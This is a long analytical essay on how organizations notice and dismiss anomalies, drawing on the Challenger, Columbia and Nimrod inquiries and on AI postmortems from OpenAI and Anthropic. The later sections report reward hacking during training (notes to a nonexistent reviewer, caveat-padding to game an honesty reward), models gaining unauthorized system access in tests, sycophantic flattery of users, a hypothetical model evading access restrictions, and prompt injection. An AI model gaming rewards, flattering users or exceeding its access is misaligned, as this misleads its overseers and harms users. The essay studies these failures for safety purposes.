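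Benner and Tushman used the earlier patents cited in each patent to judge whether the invention was exploitative, meaning that it extended knowledge the company had already used, or exploratory, meaning that it drew on knowledge new to the company. In both industries, companies with more process management produced more exploitative patents, both in number and as a share of the total. Benner and Tushman concluded that exploitation crowds out exploration.

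A growing share of exploitative patents doesn't by itself show that they crowded out exploratory ones. If a company goes from 40 exploitative and 10 exploratory patents to 60 and 10, the exploratory share falls from 20% to 14%, even though the number of exploratory patents hasn't changed. Crowding out occurred only if the company would otherwise have produced more of them. A company may also adopt ISO 9000 just as it shifts from inventing products to refining them. Following the same companies over time helps control for lasting differences between them, but not for this kind of timing. This is less of a concern for companies that adopted the standard because customers demanded it.

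Choosing a line of research also differs from noticing that a model has deleted a file. A company makes the choice over months, with budgets and meetings, while an engineer may notice the deletion in seconds. The patent study's finding therefore applies more directly to what an evaluation team works on next than to what its members notice. If managers judge the team by how quickly and reliably it runs the required suite, it may spend its development time improving existing tests, and few people would get a week to pursue an odd transcript. Benner and Tushman later proposed separating exploratory units from the units that process management governs. For an AI developer, this would mean giving some staff time to examine models without having to deliver a fixed output. The patent study gives a reason to try that arrangement but didn't test it.

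### Checking a known quantity and finding an unknown one

In the California and Gujarat trials, an outsider checked actual conditions, and the result had consequences for somebody. Ontario's hospitals themselves reported whether they had used the checklist. These settings differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the contrast fits the evidence from Copenhagen that a record of compliance can be nearly worthless as evidence that the work was done. The favorable checklist studies also involved more than handing out a form. Each of Haynes's hospitals had a local leader, received information about its own weak points and adjusted the list to fit its routines. This approach resembles the enabling kind of rule that Adler and Borys described, although Urbach and colleagues found no sign that the type of checklist made a difference in Ontario.

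An AI developer could copy the repeated pollution measurements in Gujarat by having a second team reread a random sample of transcripts that the first reviewers had passed. This should work well for faults that both teams know how to recognize. But unlike pollution levels, the importance of an unfamiliar behavior can't be checked with an instrument. Reviewers who earned credit for agreeing with the second team would have a reason to report only what they expected that team to report. The first reviewer to see something strange would then lose credit for reporting it, unless the developer investigated the disagreement before deciding who was right.

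## Accident investigations: Challenger, Columbia and Nimrod

Field studies measure injuries and complications, but they rarely show what happened after someone noticed a single odd thing. Accident investigators can sometimes find out, because they obtain the memos, minutes and emails. The records on the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia and of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, go back decades and include many warning signs that people noticed and wrote down.

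### Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of its booster rockets. Very cold weather that morning had stiffened the rubber, and hot gas escaped through a joint before the rings could seal it.

Engineers had known for years that hot gas sometimes eroded the rings, although the design did not allow for any erosion. The sociologist Diane Vaughan investigated why NASA had kept flying. According to *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an account of her research by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, press coverage had led her to expect misconduct. She studied 122,000 pages of NASA documents and 160 interviews from the presidential commission's investigation, and did her own interviews. She found that the apparent rule violations she had set out to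 study were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules". For example, the commissioners had thought NASA was recklessly waiving requirements when it issued waivers, but a waiver was a formal procedure.

Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) introduced the term normalization of deviance for the way a group comes to accept repeated warning signs as normal. In her account, NASA repeatedly went through the same sequence. Engineers found a sign of danger in the joint, and NASA officially acknowledged it. Engineers then reviewed the evidence, NASA formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When the next sign appeared, they compared it to what they had last accepted instead of the original standard.

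To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the design allows no erosion, engineers accept 1 millimeter after careful study, and each later review accepts up to 20% more than the last. After six more reviews, the limit could reach about 3 millimeters. A newcomer comparing that limit with the original design would be alarmed, even though no single review approved a large change.

The evidence also arrived in a misleading order. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that a flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, which convinced engineers they had fixed the problem. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that one of their fixes was a heat-resistant putty. Some incidents exceeded the accepted limits, but in circumstances so unusual that engineers did not expect a repeat. Eventually damage became so common that it seemed to show the machine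 was working as predicted. Every mission also had anomalies on many other parts, so the O-rings did not stand out.

Retellings of the Challenger accident often leave out how much formal review there was. Before each launch, NASA held a four-level Flight Readiness Review, which Vaughan describes as adversarial and open to all. Everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem. But senior reviewers relied on the project engineers' analysis, so the review "ratified" the engineers' conclusion, and each approval became part of the basis for the next. Staff were also convinced that they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed all the rules. Completing the process reassured them, whatever the tests found. For the O-ring damage, NASA managed the first four of the five steps from an anomaly to a decision but failed at the last.

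The people responsible for a model's release could be in the same position as NASA's senior reviewers. If they see only the evaluation team's summary, another layer of review adds no information about the model.

### The night before the launch

On the evening of January 27, with a forecast low of 22°F, 34 people in three locations joined a teleconference about the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, suspected that cold made the seals less effective, and the company recommended against launching, which it had never done before. But Aerossurance notes that the engineers supported their case with the same data they had used to justify earlier launches. Gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F, which seemed to undermine the link between cold and leaks.

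NASA's specialists questioned the argument, and Thiokol asked for a break. During the break, Thiokol's senior managers reversed the recommendation without seeking their engineers' agreement. One of the managers had been told to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The statistician Edward Tufte argues that a chart of O-ring performance on all flights would probably have changed the decision, although it is unclear how much of that data anyone had collected in one place.

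Years of approvals had made the engineers' case harder to argue, because they were asking NASA to treat as dangerous something they had repeatedly helped certify as acceptable. They had one evening to explain what had changed. An engineer who has approved a model's odd behavior in five releases would have the same difficulty objecting to it in the sixth.

According to Vaughan's summary of its report, the presidential commission instead blamed a flawed decision-making process, in which managers kept problems to themselves and took growing risks because they had gotten away with it before. The commission also found that NASA had pushed for more launches than its resources could support. Others contended that Thiokol's managers feared for their bid on a new booster contract. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's most senior representative at the launch site, opposed the launch throughout and later said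 that people at both NASA and Thiokol were untruthful after the accident. According to Aerossurance, nobody ever proved that NASA headquarters or the White House had pressed for the launch.

Vaughan acknowledges the schedule pressure, which she calls the "culture of production", and argues that engineers and managers alike saw compromises between cost, schedule and safety as normal. The disagreement is mostly about whether the managers knew they were gambling. Her theory seems strongest for the years before the launch, when engineers and managers accepted the erosion together. It explains less about the evening before the launch, because the engineers had stopped accepting the risk and their managers overruled them. Groupthink, which Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* calls the dominant explanation before Vaughan's book, also explains that evening poorly,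 since self-censorship is one of its symptoms and the engineers objected.

Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of Vaughan's book, credits her with finding that no rules were broken. By her own description, she examined in depth the three most controversial alleged violations. Her examination is good evidence against widespread rule-breaking, but it doesn't establish that everyone followed every rule.

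Deadlines also affected which problems NASA's formal process could examine fully. Vaughan reports that NASA always stopped flying to fix a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. But the schedule left no room for a thorough analysis of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be tolerating. Most anomalies in a new AI model will be ambiguous, so a developer's record of delaying releases for recognized dangers may be weak evidence of how it handles less clear problems.

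### Columbia

The shuttle *Columbia* broke apart during re-entry on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch on January 16. In *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced how NASA came to treat such strikes as routine.

Under the original specifications, the tank was not allowed to shed foam that could endanger the shuttle. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the shuttle's tiles, and NASA replaced more than 300 of them. Engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing the shuttle to fly if they had known about the debris beforehand. NASA found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with available imagery, but staff came to regard the strikes as a "turnaround" issue, meaning damage to repair before the next flight.

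NASA's categories made this easier. A problem was "in-family" if staff had seen, analyzed and understood it before. Performance outside the limits could also count as in-family once the program specifically approved it. One approval could change how staff classified the next occurrence, so the definition itself allowed the baseline shift that Vaughan describes.

The label "In-Flight Anomaly", by contrast, required NASA to resolve a problem, or show that it was safe, before the next launch. In October 2002, a piece of foam about 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off near the struts that connect the tank to the shuttle and damaged a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended the label. Managers refused, which they had never done after a known foam loss from that spot, and instead assigned an "action" to find the cause. The due date slipped until after *Columbia*'s planned return. Because the problem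 was classified only as an action, the rules did not require anyone to discuss it at *Columbia*'s readiness review, and it does not appear in the review documents.

At the readiness review for the flight before *Columbia*'s, NASA's safety office estimated a 99% probability that foam would not come off the same area again. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that foam had come off that area on seven of the 72 missions with good enough images, or about 10%. Nobody had noticed two of the seven until the Board asked NASA to review its images. Those two were missed at the second of the five steps, because NASA had the images but no one had looked at them closely enough.

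Analysts spotted the strike on *Columbia* the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. NASA staff made three separate requests for images of the wing in orbit. Rodney Rocha, an engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, wrote, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images. None of them knew of one, and the request to the military was canceled within 90 minutes of being made. Ham has said she did not know the assessment team wanted images, but she never asked the team directly.

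The engineers' concern was well founded, but managers did not act on it, partly because it did not come through the formal process. Under NASA's rules, the assessment team should have been designated a "Tiger Team" with a defined role, but it never was. Rocha sent his request through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers took it for something engineers would like to have.

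But NASA also did not always follow its own procedures. The Mission Management Team was supposed to meet every day of the flight but met five times in 16 days. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had not followed its own requirements on foam. If NASA had followed its procedures more strictly, the October foam loss would have stayed on the agenda, and managers might have listened to the engineers. Vaughan's point that people at NASA followed the rules therefore fits *Challenger* better than *Columbia*.

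The assessment team's computer model, Crater, was also misleading. It had been tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles, but engineers discounted this partly because the model had overestimated damage in tests with small debris. Those tests had little bearing on such a large piece. This resembles what Rae and Alexander call probative blindness, except that the unwarranted assurance came from the model's reputation for overestimating damage, while its actual result was alarming.

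Managers were also partly aware of the problem. During the flight, Ham read the earlier justification for flying with foam loss and emailed her boss, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". The Board concluded that her attention had moved from *Columbia* to the next launch, which NASA would have to delay if the justification was unsound. A delay threatened the February 2004 date for a major addition to the space station, and headquarters had sent managers a screensaver counting down to that date. Ham recognized that the justification was weak, so schedule pressure explains her response better than dulled attention does.

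NASA had reacted differently to a debris strike in December 1988. On the second day of that flight, mission control asked the crew to inspect the shuttle with a camera on its robotic arm. *Columbia* had no arm on its last flight, but managers also declined every other way of inspecting the shuttle. The 1988 flight was the second after the *Challenger* disaster. NASA used the same kind of review 14 years later, but people seem to have been more curious in 1988 because the disaster was recent. One pair of flights is weak evidence for this, however.

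The *Columbia* investigation is also less independent as confirmation of Vaughan's theory than it appears. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used her term for the history of the foam problem, but she had joined its staff as a researcher and writer. The documents still support the comparison.

### Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that leaking fuel had ignited on a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

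The Nimrod had a safety case, the kind of structured argument that some researchers now propose for AI models. It took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes Haddon-Cave's view that the safety case was undermined from the start by the assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

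In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) described how the Nimrod safety case was prepared. The Ministry of Defence outsourced it to the manufacturer. Nobody at the base that flew and maintained the aircraft took part, and very few people there knew that the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, when 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed XV230, had not been closed or properly mitigated. The analysis also failed to address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel could meet hot pipes.

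This differs from what happened to the O-rings. Haddon-Cave applies Vaughan's term to Nimrod fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that had caused no alarm, not to the safety case. The safety case was a new investigation and should have been a chance to look at those leaks afresh. But its writers set out to demonstrate that the aircraft was safe and would probably have reached the same conclusion about a dangerous one, so their conclusion was weak evidence of safety. The finished document then made people more confident. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that the safety case diverted resources from managing safety, which is an example of displacement.

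The Air Force might not have done better without a safety case. The belief that the aircraft was safe predated it, and fewer documents would not have changed that belief. Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", keep them short, and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role in writing them. An AI developer could follow this advice by asking its testers for the best argument that a model is dangerous before anyone drafts the argument that it is safe.

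### Faults that the same process caught

Like the accident reports on failed audits, these investigations leave out the occasions when the process worked. Suppose a space agency's reviewers considered 500 anomalies. They stopped flights to fix 40 dangerous ones and accepted the other 460, two of which later caused disasters. An investigator would study the two disasters and might find every feature of normalization in the files. But the files on the other 458 accepted anomalies might look the same, and the accident report would leave out the 40 successes. The investigator also couldn't tell whether a less formal process would have caught more or fewer than 40.

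Hindsight makes the problem worse. Anyone who knows that foam destroyed *Columbia* can trace the foam problem through 22 years of records, but NASA's engineers saw it among many other problems, some of which looked more serious. Vaughan notes that NASA began recording all anomalies and tracking trends after *Challenger*, and that any mistakes these changes prevented tend to be overlooked after a second disaster. The evidence on safety cases has the same gap. Sujan et al. (2016) report that critics link poor safety cases to accidents, and that studies found little evidence of how well safety cases work as a regulatory tool.

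Investigators could learn more from a comparison group of dismissed anomalies that did not lead to an accident. After *Columbia*, NASA set up an engineering center to check whether recurring anomalies that engineers had judged harmless really were. An AI developer could check a random sample of the odd behaviors its staff had explained away and estimate how often such explanations were wrong, without waiting for an accident.

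### Near-miss experiments

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, 2008) describes an experiment in which students, NASA staff and contractors judged a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission. Short of time, the manager had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw and gone without a peer review. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the researchers varied the outcome. In one version the mission succeeded without trouble, in another the flaw caused a problem and only luck saved the spacecraft, and in a third the spacecraft was lost.

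Participants judged the manager about as favorably after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free success, and less favorably after the failure. The manager's decisions were identical in each case, so the differences in judgment came from the outcome. Many participants were given evidence of a flaw and still treated the mission as a success.

Dillon and Tinsley also ran a simulation in which participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather that might damage it. Those who learned that the rover had come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to drive on than those without this history. In later work with Matthew Cronin, they found that participants took fewer precautions than people who had heard of no near miss when a near miss was described as a disaster successfully avoided. When the description emphasized how close the disaster had come, participants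 took about as many precautions as that group.

Some reassurance is reasonable, because a hazard that keeps failing to cause harm probably is less dangerous than one with no history. The question is how much. Suppose someone has no idea how likely a foam loss of the kind that hit *Columbia* is to destroy a shuttle, and so considers every probability from 0 to 100% equally likely. After *n* harmless losses, the estimate should be

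P(next loss destroys the shuttle) = 1 / (n + 2)

With no history, this gives 50%. NASA's slides listed three such losses, which lowers the estimate to 20%. If foam comes off on a tenth of flights, the risk is 2% per flight. Engineers had reason to start from a much lower figure than 50%, because foam is light, but the three losses added very little evidence that such losses were safe. Even if each loss had a 63% chance of destroying the shuttle, three harmless ones in a row would happen about 5% of the time.

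The slides gave a more comforting number, 112 flights without serious damage from foam. Most of those flights are not known to have lost any foam from this spot, so they were weak evidence of what would happen when a large piece hit the wing. An AI developer might similarly report "no harm in 10 million sessions". If the model did something strange in only three of those sessions, the developer has only three observations of what that behavior leads to.

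The experiments support part of Vaughan's mechanism by showing that people come to accept a danger after lucky outcomes, even without a formal process. The participants decided alone, in one session, with nothing real at stake and no review board to record their judgment as a precedent. Formal review might prolong the bias by turning one person's judgment into the official baseline. Or it might correct the bias by making people compare each event with the original specification. The experiments didn't test which effect is stronger.

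### The term applied to AI

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in a 2025 essay on his blog Embrace The Red, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He uses the term for a gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, especially when the models act as agents. His main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. In extracts quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who also writes about prompt injection, Rehberger argues that companies let untrusted output trigger consequential actions, find that it usually goes well, and then reduce or skip human oversight. He says they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

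That last point closely matches both the near-miss experiments and NASA's use of 112 safe flights. The comparison may understate the problem, because an attacker can choose when and how to attack, while the foam that hit Columbia's wing was not aimed at a weak point. A record without attacks is therefore even weaker evidence of safety than a record without accidents.

The rest of the comparison is looser. In Vaughan's account, NASA had a written expectation about the joint, engineers recorded each departure from it, and a formal review accepted each departure based on analysis. Rehberger describes companies departing from a principle of good security, which is never to trust a model's output. Some of them may never have adopted that principle, in which case they had no standard of their own to drift from. Skipping human oversight because "it worked last time" is also closer to neglecting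 a safeguard than to approving an anomaly through review. Willison moves further from Vaughan when he explains deviance as "ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing their standards", since Vaughan's surprising finding was that people at NASA could drift into danger while following the protocols.

If staff skip required checks, a company can enforce them. Stricter enforcement won't help if reviewers carry out the checks and still approve a little more each time, because it will produce the same approvals with more complete records. Rehberger's essay is a plausible warning about skipped checks, but it doesn't show that approvals are loosening in this way at AI companies.

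A developer's own documents could show that it had gradually come to accept unexpected model behavior. Investigators would need an early statement of how the company expected its models to behave, records of later departures from it, and release decisions that cite earlier acceptances. In a hypothetical example, a company finds that its model tries to get around access restrictions in 0.5% of test runs and accepts this after a careful investigation. Each of the next five models does so 20% more often than the one before, and each time the reviewers write that the rate is similar to the previous model's. The fifth of these models has a rate of about 1.2%. Each comparison is accurate, but nobody asks whether the people who accepted 0.5% would have accepted 1.2%.

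## Surprises in training and release, and who noticed them

Accident investigators could work from NASA's memos and emails, but most of the evidence about missed surprises in AI models comes from postmortems, in which a developer explains what went wrong with its own product. The developer chooses what to include, but several postmortems record who first noticed the odd behavior and what the tests showed at the time.

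### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then its flagship model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter explanation OpenAI published earlier the same week, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

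OpenAI's update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. During reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes favor agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

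OpenAI's review had several parts. In offline evaluations, OpenAI ran the model on fixed datasets covering math, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on the harm a malicious user could do, and OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. Models that might be at the frontier also went through red teaming and checks for severe dangers. Experienced model designers spent significant time talking with each new model, a practice OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use.

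The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for a while, but no deployment test tracked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't call it sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

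OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because of the testers' subjective doubts alone. It launched the update, and says it did so because the users who had tried the model responded positively. By Sunday, April 27, two days after the rollout finished, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

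The testers talked to the model at length, so the first two of the five steps, recording and looking, succeeded. They also reported their doubts. The people who could stop the launch considered those doubts but went ahead, so the final step, action, failed. The testers had only partly recognized the behavior, which may have contributed. If a tester had written that the model agreed with everything she said, managers could have checked that in an afternoon, but "slightly off" gave them very little to check.

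The Decoder gives a different account, in which the company's Model Behavior team found the candidate, labeled "HH" internally, too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management approved it anyway to prioritize engagement, according to The Decoder, because users in the A/B test had come back more often. If this is correct, the team recognized the problem and the failure was a commercial choice. This account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy was never explicitly flagged in hands-on testing. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) takes OpenAI's side on motive. He writes that people who train model behavior at the leading companies are not thinking about user retention at all, but he is relying on what those people told him.

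### Too much trust in metrics, or too little process

OpenAI's explanation of the launch is that staff had a warning but gave more weight to good test results, which fits reassurance well. Lambert estimates that a release like this involves hundreds of signals, and argues that with so many, "it's easy to get lulled into thinking they're complete enough". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

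The A/B test was especially poor evidence about this fault because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by them, so a flattering model would tend to do well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sycophantic update wins such a test 80% of the time and a sound one 60%. A win is then 1.33 times as likely if the model is sycophantic, and it should raise a manager's suspicion of sycophancy from, say, 5% to about 6.6%. A good result here could therefore be weak evidence of the fault, at least for a manager who had thought of sycophancy, whereas a pass in the earlier worked calculation was weak evidence of safety.

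OpenAI also gives a reason to want more formal process, writing that its review of general model behavior was "less robust and formalized" than its review of the safety risks it was tracking. Sycophancy was foreseeable, since researchers had published on it for years. OpenAI was also researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not yet become part of the deployment process. A required sycophancy test would have given the people deciding on the launch a bad result to weigh against the good ones.

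Both explanations can be true because they concern different failures. The coverage gap explains why no score was alarming, while reassurance explains why the testers' doubts had so little influence. On OpenAI's account, reassurance matters more for the launch decision, since the company had a warning even without the missing test.

It is less clear that the decision to launch looked unreasonable at the time, because OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers raised false alarms. Lambert says odd models are common, and testers can struggle to work out what is wrong or to convince themselves that anything is. If OpenAI's testers had called about half of all updates "slightly off", launching would have been easier to defend.

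OpenAI's promised changes respond to both explanations. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, which closes that gap. It also promised to approve model behavior explicitly for each launch, and to block launches on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. These rules add formal process, but they protect open-ended testing because a tester with a vague doubt can now cite a rule. OpenAI also promised an optional "alpha" phase before some launches for users willing to give feedback, and notes on known limitations even for small updates. It had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle.

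### Complaints that the evaluations did not confirm

OpenAI at least had testers who sensed a problem before the launch, but it was mainly users who noticed when the answers from Anthropic's Claude deteriorated in August 2025. By late that month, developers were sharing examples of bad output on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, and some suspected that Anthropic was quietly limiting the model. Three separate faults in the systems that run Claude had changed its behavior in ways Anthropic did not expect, although the model itself was the same.

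McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, describes three faults. From August 5, a routing error sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had configured for a different purpose. A second fault, from August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. In the third, a shortcut for finding the most probable next words sometimes dropped the most probable one. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, which also hid this deeper fault. They removed the workaround on August 26 because they believed they had fixed the cause.

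At first the routing error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on August 29 made it far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. Complaints jumped on August 29, but staff did not immediately connect them with the change. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the end of the error to September 4, a month after it began. In the log, the company thanks users for detailed reports that helped identify and isolate the bugs.

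Willison's *Anthropic* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An average score can also hide such a fault. Suppose an evaluation suite has 500 tasks, Claude normally solves 80% of them, and the fault cuts this to 60% for the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, the expected score falls by 0.16 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.8 points in either direction. Even if it affects 16% of requests, the score falls by only 3.2 points. The suite would need about 250,000 tasks for a 0.16-point drop to be twice the typical random variation.

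Individual users could see much more because routing was "sticky". Someone whose request went to the wrong server would probably have follow-up messages sent there too, and a user who gets ten poor answers in a row notices even if the average over all users barely changes. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message during the episode.

Anthropic's privacy rules also made the third step, recognition, harder, because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Formal process did restrict what staff could see here, but the case is unusual because the rules exist for a good reason and have nothing to do with testing. Otherwise the episode looks mostly like a coverage gap. Nothing in the postmortem suggests that staff dismissed complaints because the scores were good, although normal scores are unlikely to have made the complaints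 seem more urgent.

Anthropic promised to make its evaluations more sensitive and to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), found the apparent absence of unit tests more interesting. A unit test checks whether one small piece of software gives the right output. If he is right, Anthropic needed more process, but an older kind than whole-model evaluation.

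### Similar cases in 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published another postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces users' complaints about its programming tool to three changes. One, from March 4, lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Anthropic knew from its tests that this made the model slightly less intelligent, so the surprise was mainly that users disliked the trade. The other two changes involved behavior that Anthropic did not expect.

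On March 26 Anthropic released an efficiency measure meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after an hour away. Because of a bug, the reasoning was also cleared at every later turn, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The change had passed multiple human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and one of them, a change in how the tool displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on April 10.

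The third change, made on April 16, was an instruction for Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more. Anthropic "felt confident" about the instruction after several weeks of internal testing and no drop in the evaluations it had chosen to run. While investigating the complaints, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. This is closer to reassurance than anything in the 2025 postmortem, because passed tests made people confident about a change that another available test would have cast doubt on, and they ran that test only after users complained.

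By then Anthropic had lost some of the goodwill it depended on for reports. Fortune (2026) found users who said they felt "gaslit" by the company's responses and others who said they had canceled their subscriptions. The company's remedies include having more staff use the exact public version, which should help with the first two steps, since employees can only notice faults they encounter. Anthropic also had newer models review the faulty code change. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. However, the engineers already knew which change was at fault, so the test gives little indication of how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise on ordinary changes.

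OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit in its models, which mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often beginning with GPT-5.1. Staff discovered it after users complained in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar, not through a falling evaluation score or a jump in a training metric. When staff began checking for verbal tics, a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked them to include "goblin" and "gremlin". They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the GPT-5.1 launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

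The numbers "did not look especially alarming" to OpenAI, and it did not find the cause until after GPT-5.4, when users and staff noticed an even larger increase. One optional personality, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere. A reward meant to encourage the personality had favored answers that mentioned creatures, and the habit had spread to answers given without the personality. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, so it had the habit too. Employees noticed at once when they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

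OpenAI was probably right not to treat goblins as an emergency in November. But waiting roughly four months let a training fault reach another model, and the same fault could have spread a more harmful behavior than a figure of speech. The case also supports giving individual employees a way to widen an inquiry, because the November check covered goblins only after one researcher asked.

User complaints do not always point to a single fault, though. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints that Codex had been getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex Team, 2025) reported shifts in behavior over time and some smaller faults, but no conclusive large issue. A busy team might reasonably have left many of those smaller faults alone. Complaints are therefore worth investigating, even though some waves of them will not reveal a major bug.

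### Surprises during training

A developer can also notice an anomaly before a model is finished, when the remedy is to retrain it. Anthropic described several such cases in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which it published after its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests that year. Most of the cases involve reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task.

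In February 2026, Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning when the model started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some tasks mentioned a reviewer, but the notes also appeared on tasks that did not. The model had also learned to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty by piling disclaimers and caveats onto its answers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the exercises that had taught these habits, and resumed from a saved version of the model without them.

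All five steps worked quickly here. The notes were odd only to someone who knew that the task contained no reviewer, which supports Kuhn's point that people need precise expectations to see an anomaly. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person reading transcripts or an automated monitor caught the notes first, so we can't tell which method deserves the credit. The company was willing to give up several days of work over a behavior that had not yet hurt anyone.

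The company was less successful with the exercises themselves, which developers call environments. Each one sets the model a task and scores the result. Anthropic had been building monitoring tools since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to cheat it had discovered only late in training. By spring 2026 an automated system was reviewing every environment before and during training, but Anthropic was producing new ones faster than the system could vet them. Staff had to judge each environment the system flagged, and problems arrived faster than they could filter or fix them.

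Around the same time, Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, in a fraction of its training runs. Developers try hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning, which would leave fewer signs of trouble for people reading the transcripts. The company traced the fault to several misconfigurations and found other problems that had built up in messy code.

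In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software, wrote a specification that every environment and reward had to meet, and asked the people responsible for each environment to test and repair it. Every repaired environment then needed a new certification before returning to training. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of its environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to tasks that did not work.

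Formal process seems to have found many problems here that informal effort had missed. But the freeze also gave staff a month without new environments to check, and careful looking in that time might have found many of the same faults without a specification or certificates. People seldom get a month like that unless a rule stops other work, so the freeze may have been necessary even if the specification and certificates were not.

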